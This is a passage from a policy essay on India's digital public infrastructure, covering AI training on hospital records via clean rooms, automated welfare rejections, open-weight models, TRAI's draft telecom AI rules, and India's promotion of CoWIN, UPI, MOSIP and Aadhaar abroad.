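Protection at this stage has to come from rules on retention and discrimination, and from inspectors who can examine the lender's systems. The Reserve Bank has started on this, and a committee report in 2025 made 26 recommendations on AI in finance, according to the law firm JSA (2025). Supervision of the consent system also needs attention. Trikanad and colleagues studied six systems, including the Account Aggregator network, and found that private companies perform key functions and in some cases also handle oversight.

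### Hospital records as training data

Suppose a company asks fifty hospitals for chest X-rays to train a model that detects tuberculosis. The patients supplied these X-rays for treatment. Gateway House explains that under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, consent must relate to a specified purpose and cover only the data necessary for it. Consent to treatment therefore does not automatically permit training, although the Act allows some legitimate uses without consent.

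iSPIRT has designed an extension of DEPA for this situation, called DEPA Training. The hospitals remove names and other identifiers, then load the encrypted records into a "clean room", a computing environment whose hardware prevents even its operator from reading them. The company sends in its training code. An electronic contract sets out which records the code may use and for what, and the company takes away a trained model without ever receiving the X-rays.

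The design can also add random noise during training to limit what the model reveals about any one patient. The usual standard, differential privacy, requires that adding or removing one patient's records changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, and the model reveals almost nothing about whether that patient was in the data. If ε is 3, the factor is about 20. The privacy loss can accumulate, so ten training runs at 0.1 may add up to 1. More noise protects patients better but usually makes the model less accurate, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy to give up.

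DEPA Training is at a much earlier stage than the Account Aggregator network. iSPIRT has released code and sample scenarios, but there is little public evidence of hospitals using it routinely.

If a clean room worked as designed, it would address a weakness in stripping names from data. Respondents told TRAI in 2018 that researchers had re-identified people in supposedly anonymous data, and TRAI recommended a study to set standards. A clean room could also log every training run, so an auditor could check which hospitals' records went into the model.

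It would do less to help people withdraw their data. A patient can tell a hospital to delete an X-ray, but a model may already have been trained on it. The Guidelines suggest "machine unlearning", removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, but this is hard to do reliably without retraining the model.

Lawful data doesn't guarantee a good model either. If most of the X-rays used for training come from well-equipped city hospitals, the model may miss tuberculosis in images from an old machine in a village clinic. Only clinical testing in such places would reveal this, and the law would still have to settle who pays when a missed diagnosis injures someone. Sharma argues for keeping health records in many places to protect against theft, but this doesn't prevent a model from producing wrong results from lawfully used records.

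### A wrongly rejected welfare claim

Many people who are eligible for welfare schemes never discover them or manage to apply, so NITI Aayog wants "benefits finding beneficiaries". As well as helping to catch fraud, AI could find some of these people by searching existing records.

But a similar model could also exclude eligible people. If 4 million people are eligible for a state pension and a model wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, 40,000 people are rejected. All of them might have a valid Aadhaar number, accurate records and a complete log of the decision. Asking for their consent does not protect them, because people who need the pension cannot realistically refuse the data check.

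Logs are still valuable here because they can record the data the model used, the version that ran, and the name of any official who reviewed the result. Without these, a claimant has little chance of showing what went wrong. The designers could also program the payment system to keep paying until an official confirms a rejection. The ration shops lacked such a safeguard, and it is probably the best use of techno-legal regulation in welfare.

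Somebody has to require that default, though, because a finance ministry that wants quick savings has a reason to choose the opposite one, and the software would apply either. Claimants need a legal right to be given reasons and to a prompt appeal, and the department should have to measure wrongful rejections before it launches the model. Gateway House also notes that the constitution requires the state to have legal authority, a legitimate aim and proportionate means when it infringes privacy.

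### A model that anyone can download

NPCI can block a bad payment at its switch, but a model with downloadable weights has no such central control point. Anyone who has the weights, which are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour, can run the model on their own machines without a consent manager handling the request or a public body keeping a log. Users can also remove many of the developer's safeguards by training the model further. A licence may forbid this, but courts can enforce it only against people they can find.

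Infrastructure can give the government some influence over a model before its release. The government could require safety tests from any developer that uses its subsidised processors, or refuse sensitive datasets to developers who plan to publish their weights. These conditions would not bind a developer abroad, or one that buys its own processors.

It can also control what a downloaded model can access. UIDAI could refuse authentication requests from an AI agent that had not passed its tests, and a hospital network could do the same for patient records. That would protect those systems, but the same model could still write scam messages or malicious code on a laptop.

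Kant wants AI to be open-source and to follow UPI, but these aims are hard to reconcile. UPI's operator can enforce rules because it controls a central system that it does not give away. Publishing a model's weights helps small companies and researchers who could never afford to train a large model, but it also removes that central control. For the most capable models, a government concerned about misuse would need to require testing before release and make developers liable, since published weights are practically impossible to recall.

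### TRAI's draft rules for telecom AI

TRAI's recent work on AI is more conventional. On 30 October 2026, just over six years after Sharma's term ended, it released draft guidelines for applying the national AI Governance Guidelines to telecoms, with comments due by 27 November, according to Prokerala's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026).

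*TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms* (Kumar, 2026) describes operators' main duties under the proposal. Each operator would set up a board-approved committee, led by a senior executive, to review its AI systems at least once a year. It would classify every system as high, medium or low risk. Software that manages network traffic could count as high-risk because a mistake might cut off a whole area, while a chatbot for routine questions might rank lower. Before deploying a system, the operator would check that it works correctly, fairly and reliably. Employees would then monitor it and step in when it went wrong.

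According to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026), telecom operators would be responsible for their AI systems, including any harmful decisions made by systems they buy from vendors, and would report serious failures to the regulator.

Little of this needs a shared technical system. TRAI proposes to regulate identifiable companies that already depend on licences, and to make people inside them responsible for outcomes. That addresses the parts of the lender and welfare cases that consent records don't cover. The Pioneer's *TRAI chief urges safeguards and oversight for telecom AI* (2026) reported that although TRAI's chairman, Anil Kumar Lahoti, asked for decision logs in September, he also asked for testing and a quick way to override mistakes.

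The draft also has weaknesses. Operators would do the classifying, and they have a reason to prefer the lower categories. TRAI has not yet set deadlines for reporting incidents, according to Free Press Journal's *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*. The approach works best with a few large companies to supervise, so it would be no better than DEPA at controlling an anonymous user with downloaded model weights.

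### Whether skill at building DPI carries over to AI

Even if the technology transfers only in part, the experience of building it might make a government better at regulating AI. Tharran (2026), in *From Digital Public Infrastructure to AI Governance*, tests this by comparing India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya. The study uses a "most-different-systems" design, which selects countries that differ in many ways so that any pattern they share is less likely to come from a common background. It traces six ways DPI experience might produce the capacity to govern AI.

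Tharran divides that capacity into seven parts: regulation, enforcement, technical skill, coordination, accountability, data governance and computing power. The division is sensible because a state that runs databases well can still be bad at punishing companies. Tharran weighs three hypotheses: DPI capacity might transfer directly to AI governance, AI might be too different for the experience to help much, or the capacity might transfer only under certain conditions.

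The evidence suggests that experience with DPI can partly help a country govern data and AI, but only if the country also has independent regulators, enforceable data protection law and ways to hold officials accountable. DPI programmes do not produce these by themselves.

That fits the four cases, but four countries cannot settle the matter. They differ in so many ways that it is hard to separate the effect of an independent regulator from that of, say, wealth or stronger courts. The favoured hypothesis was also easier to confirm than its rivals, since almost any mixed record is compatible with it. Data governance and computing power are close to what DPI programmes already build, so some transfer was likely from the start. Tharran calls for further comparative and quantitative work.

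India meets the conditions only partly. It has had a data protection act since 2023, but *Before India Exports Digital Public Infrastructure, It Should Define It at Home* (Rajkotwala and Jadhav, 2026) points out that no Indian statute defines DPI or the safeguards that should come with it. Trikanad and colleagues found no active forum for public participation in any of their six systems. In May 2026 the government's chief economic adviser, V. Anantha Nageswaran, named data governance and interoperability among DPI's remaining challenges, according to Rediff's *Digital Access, Data Governance Remain Challenges For India's DPI* (2026). Admirers usually count interoperability as India Stack's main strength.

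## India's promotion of the model abroad since the 2023 G20

Indian law does not define DPI, but the government has spent several years offering it to other countries. This effort became much more visible in 2023, when India held the G20 presidency.

### What the G20 agreed

G20 leaders adopted a declaration in New Delhi in September 2023, and the G20 Research Group has published the full text. As a political statement rather than a treaty, the declaration is not legally binding. Its verbs still show how strongly the leaders supported each item, because they "welcome" what they approve of and "take note of" what they only acknowledge.

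The G20 leaders welcomed the DPI framework that their ministers had agreed the month before, but called it "voluntary and suggested". They also welcomed India's plan for a Global Digital Public Infrastructure Repository, a website where countries can describe their systems for others to study. They only took note of the One Future Alliance, through which India proposed to give poorer countries training, technical help and money for building DPI.

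The framework has been useful mainly as a definition. Rajkotwala and Jadhav, for example, take theirs from the leaders' declaration. The repository is online, and IIPP's *State of DPI Report 2025* (2025), from University College London, acknowledges it. There is little sign that the One Future Alliance ever started. Press Information Bureau's *The Digital India* (2026), a government review of eleven years of digital programmes, lists the repository among India's achievements but not the alliance. A Social Impact Fund may have taken over some of the alliance's purpose. SuperKalam (2026), a website for exam candidates, reports that the fund has approval to support DPI pilots in developing countries.

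India's task force on DPI, which Kant and Nilekani co-chaired, published its final, non-binding report in July 2024. According to Governance Now's *Report of India's G20 Task Force on Digital Public Infrastructure released* (2024), the task force wanted an existing international body to promote DPI and expected Brazil and South Africa to continue the work during their G20 presidencies.

In 2023 the G20 leaders addressed AI in a separate passage from DPI. They reaffirmed the G20's 2019 AI principles and promised a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation, but did not propose DPI as a way to govern AI. A follow-up declaration in late 2024, which the Prime Minister's Office published, connected the two. Its signatories expected DPI "augmented by artificial intelligence" to create jobs and improve health and education, which is "AI for DPI" rather than AI governance.

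### Sharma and the offer of CoWIN

Sharma was most directly involved in exporting Indian systems when India offered other countries CoWIN, the vaccination platform he led. In June 2021 he said that about 50 countries, including Canada, Mexico and Nigeria, were interested in a similar system. According to ThePrint, he added that Modi had told officials to prepare an open-source version and give it away. *PM addresses CoWIN Global Conclave*, from the Prime Minister's Office, records that the government held an international conference on 5 July to present CoWIN as a gift to the world. More than 140 countries took part, and nearly a dozen said they were interested in learning from the platform and considering it for their own use.

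Sharma's agency planned to certify private companies to install CoWIN abroad. Six firms, including Tata Consultancy Services, Deloitte and KPMG, had met its technical criteria, according to Money9's *CoWin goes global*. The software was free, but a country would presumably still have had to pay someone to adapt and run it.

By July 2022 India had signed one agreement to share CoWIN, with Guyana, and Sharma said that talks with "a couple of other nations" were well advanced. According to the Guyana Chronicle's *India signs MoU with Guyana for sharing CoWIN app*, he explained that vaccination follows almost the same cycle everywhere, so local contractors would need to change only some data fields and settings. He also said that CoWIN "does not store or share any personal data", yet called it the single source of truth on whether a person had been vaccinated. These statements are hard to reconcile,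 because a vaccination record is personal data. A foreign health ministry would need to know who held those records.

Guyana wanted CoWIN because people were forging paper vaccination cards. Its health minister, Frank Anthony, planned to move the country's existing records into the software and use it to issue electronic cards, according to *Electronic vaccination card closer*, from Guyana's Department of Public Information. An undated Guyana Times article, *Software being sourced to complete COVID-19 vaccine booklet digitalisation*, reported that the ministry still hoped to conclude talks and get the software. It also claimed that more than 70 countries were using CoWIN, which does not fit Sharma's account of a single signed agreement.

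Global DPI Repository's *Co-WIN* lists the agreement with Guyana, but there is no clear public evidence that Guyana ever put the platform into service. This may be partly because the agreement came well over a year after countries began vaccinating, when much of the need had passed. Although CoWIN handled a huge campaign in India, its record abroad consists mostly of announcements.

### What other countries have adopted

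India had signed memorandums of understanding on DPI with 24 countries by February 2026. IANS's *India strengthens global digital cooperation through DPI partnerships with 24 countries* (2026) reports that these provide for workshops, feasibility studies, pilots and the exchange of expertise. A country that has signed one has not necessarily adopted India's model or built anything.

DigiLocker is India's clearest current attempt to export a running service. By July 2026 Kenya had concluded an agreement to implement it, and developers had begun work on a basic version for Cuba. Neither country yet has a DigiLocker service in documented public use. India was also talking to Guyana and several other countries about other software, including a telemedicine service and a hospital management system.

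Open-source code has spread more widely. The Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) is software that governments can use to build national identity systems. *The Aadhaar Paradox* (Trikanad, 2026) describes it as a way of packaging Aadhaar's architecture for export. But MOSIP is separate from Aadhaar, whose source code is closed, so Rajkotwala and Jadhav are wrong to call the code on offer "the open source platform underlying Aadhaar". The Philippines built its national identity system on MOSIP and has registered tens of millions of people. A government that adopts MOSIP can inspect and change the code without India's permission, but must still get biometric matching software from a supplier.

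In August 2026 India offered to share more open-source systems with the other members of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The junior communications minister, Chandra Sekhar Pemmasani, argued that this would spare them high licensing costs, according to IANS's *Digital public infrastructure key to sustainable development across Global South* (2026).

Technical standards could spread without Indian software, because a country can follow a common message format using its own code. India's task force hoped for this, and Biometric Update's *India G20 Task Force report defines course of global DPI development* describes the task force's model as one that would apply worldwide through agreed standards. It is hard to identify a government that has formally adopted an Indian standard. With CoWIN, India instead followed an outside standard, designing its international vaccination certificate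 to match one from the World Health Organization.

Payment links are the export officials advertise most. A link lets an Indian traveller pay a foreign shop from an Indian bank account by scanning a QR code. Having a link does not mean that local people use UPI to pay each other. Cambodia, for example, had a working link for travellers by June 2026.

Counts of the countries where UPI is live vary. *UPI Clocks Record Growth In 5 Years* (Mehta, 2026) reports that the finance ministry told Parliament UPI was live in 12 countries in June 2026, while the Press Information Bureau gave nine in the same month. Some of the discrepancy comes from counting announced launches as live ones. *The UPI Gambit* (Singh, 2026) includes Uzbekistan in its count of 11, although the foreign ministry expected the rollout there within a year.

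Use is a better measure of UPI's reach abroad. Singh reports about 1.49 million cross-border UPI payments in the financial year 2025–26, nearly double the year before, or about 4,100 a day across all countries. Roughly one in 160,000 of the 241.6 billion UPI payments that year crossed a border. NPCI's international subsidiary also helps other countries build their own payment systems, which could matter much more than tourists' purchases.

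India also advises other governments. The Centre for Digital Public Infrastructure (CDPI) offers them free help with choosing, designing and launching systems. CDPI's *Accelerating DPI execution for 25+ countries* gives its reach as more than 25 countries. Officials from Kenya, Rwanda, Nepal, Indonesia and South Africa have recently visited the agencies that run India's systems. The effect of the advice is difficult to measure because a government may consider it carefully and still build something quite different.

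### What foreign governments hear about Aadhaar

Trikanad argues that India has made Aadhaar attractive abroad by leaving out its failures at home. As promoters changed the label from Aadhaar to India Stack and then to DPI, a disputed identity programme came to look like neutral "rails". The promoters treat people's loss of welfare as a local implementation problem. Trikanad worries that a country with weaker courts and little data protection might copy the technology without the limits that India's Supreme Court placed on it.

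Officials' published material largely supports this claim about what they tell foreigners. The Press Information Bureau's review describes Aadhaar as a global benchmark and does not discuss the families who lost their rations. It presents as a success that more than 98 per cent of subsidised grain is now distributed after an Aadhaar check. But that figure covers only grain that was distributed, so it cannot show how many households failed the check and received none.

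The government says foreign delegations do hear about difficulties. Jitin Prasada, the junior electronics minister, told Parliament that study visits let them discuss implementation challenges with UIDAI, NPCI and other agencies. These discussions are useful, but the agencies have an interest in promoting the model. A delegation would get a fuller picture if it also spent a day at a ration shop, and some of Aadhaar's critics have offered to arrange field visits.

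### Whether to copy biometric identity

India's offer of the model to other countries appears in a statement of 10 December 2025, which Kafila's *Beware of Aadhaar* (2025) reproduces. More than 50 organisations and 200 individuals endorsed it, including Khera, the economist Jean Drèze and the retired judge A. P. Shah. They call Aadhaar "a failed and objectionable model" and urge other countries not to replicate it, "certainly not in its Indian version".

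Besides worn fingerprints, the signatories complain of wrong names and birth dates in many records. UIDAI restricts corrections, so people have to change their other documents to match the mistake. Poor people who lose their number have made long, expensive trips to recover it, and some never succeeded. The signatories also fear that a central database of everyone's biometrics, linked to many other databases, could become a tool of social control.

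Evidence could settle a good part of this. Researchers can measure how often checks fail, how long corrections take and how many people lose benefits, and another country could do better on all three. But the disagreement over the central database is about how far to trust the state. Someone who thinks no government should hold its whole population's fingerprints would still object if every fingerprint reader worked perfectly.

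Supporters reply that people without an identity document are shut out too, and that a country can choose the components it wants. At the launch of the task force report, Nilekani said DPI was "no longer a choice or a luxury" for governments with social goals. The need for identity documents does not prove a need for biometrics, though, and the signatories say many countries have less intrusive systems that work.

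The argument that countries can choose which parts of the model to copy is stronger. France and Singapore have connected to UPI without enrolling anyone in Aadhaar, and a country could build instant payments around its existing identity cards. It could also use MOSIP while keeping a paper alternative for every public service. Selective copying answers much of the criticism of Aadhaar, but only if the government choosing the parts cares about the same risks as the critics.

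### Conditions particular to India

Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025) argues that the model grew out of an unusual alliance between software entrepreneurs and the government in the 2010s. India's large software industry had grown by serving Western clients, but foreign competitors and cloud computing were squeezing it. Some of its entrepreneurs founded iSPIRT in 2013 to help create a market at home. The government elected in 2014 also wanted digital systems, and had the power to make people use them.

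Other well-timed changes helped digital payments spread in India. In November 2016 the government cancelled banknotes worth 86 per cent of the currency, and the number of digital payments rose sixfold within two months. Cheap Chinese phones arrived and mobile data prices fell sharply. The state subsidised UPI from 2018, so payments were free for users. Few countries could reproduce this combination, and few would want to repeat the banknote cancellation.

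These conditions probably explain why UPI got started so quickly, but they explain the following decade less convincingly. UPI carried only 17.8 million payments in the financial year of the banknote ban, less than 0.01% of its recent annual total, and people kept using it long after the cash came back. Brazil's central bank launched a very successful instant payment system, Pix, in 2020 without a banknote ban or a software lobby like India's. So shared payment systems can work elsewhere, though Pix is Brazil's own design and can't be credited to Indian exports.

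The rest of the model has less support. Outlook Business' *Why India's Digital Infrastructure Struggles Beyond UPI and Aadhaar* suggests that newer platforms have trouble matching those two successes even in India. It describes a woman in Varanasi who missed a university deadline because DigiLocker could not fetch her school certificates. One failure proves little, but a good interface is no use if the school board's records are missing or badly organised, and many countries that India advises have similarly poor records.

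Indian officials describe their systems as modular, so that each country can adapt them. The dispute over the model's use abroad is mainly about evidence, and figures from other countries could resolve it. If Kenya launches DigiLocker, the useful numbers will be how many Kenyans fetch a document with it and how many requests fail. According to IANS's *India's UPI payment system is forging ahead* (2026), India is now asking some merchants to pay for UPI because banks find it costly to run. A country that copies the free, subsidized version will eventually have to find the money as well.

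### Accountability and dependence on foreign firms

India's Right to Information Act lets citizens demand records from government offices, but Rajkotwala and Jadhav point out that it does not cover the not-for-profit companies behind UPI, ONDC and Digi Yatra. NPCI sets the rules for UPI's apps and also promotes its own app, BHIM, which competes with them. In 2016, a finance ministry committee recommended separating the infrastructure from the regulatory role, but the recommendation was not binding.

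Digi Yatra uses facial recognition to check in passengers at airports. The government maintained that travellers' data stayed on their phones and was shared only with airports. In 2024, reporters who examined the original app alleged that it also sent data to cloud servers associated with the private company that built it. No law had required an independent assessment before launch. The foundation that runs Digi Yatra is now in court with that company over who owns the software. The foundation's chief executive wants "DPI status" so that the system can expand into hotels, offices and exams.

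The facts about NPCI's legal position are largely undisputed. Its defenders can argue that the Reserve Bank supervises it, and that a specialist regulator may oversee a payment network better than citizens filing requests for documents. Critics want both regulatory supervision and public access to documents. How much secrecy to accept in return for a fast and reliable service is largely a question of values. A country can copy the technology without the company structure, and could make its own operator subject to freedom of information law from the start.

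Supporters also argue that the alternative is to depend on foreign card networks. One admirer quoted by IANS says UPI showed that a country can build a huge payment system and keep control of it, rather than hand it to Visa, Mastercard or other foreign owners. A foreign card network is no more answerable to local citizens than NPCI is to Indians, and it can raise its fees or withdraw. This is a good argument for a domestic payment switch but a weaker one for buying from India, which is also a foreign supplier. Even on UPI, Google runs one of the largest apps.

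How much independence is worth to a country is a political choice, but a government can check before it signs whether a particular deal provides it. It can find out whether it will hold the source code, where the data will be stored and whether another contractor could take over. Citizens may find this harder to check when the deal includes a non-disclosure agreement, as Kenya's arrangement for DigiLocker does.
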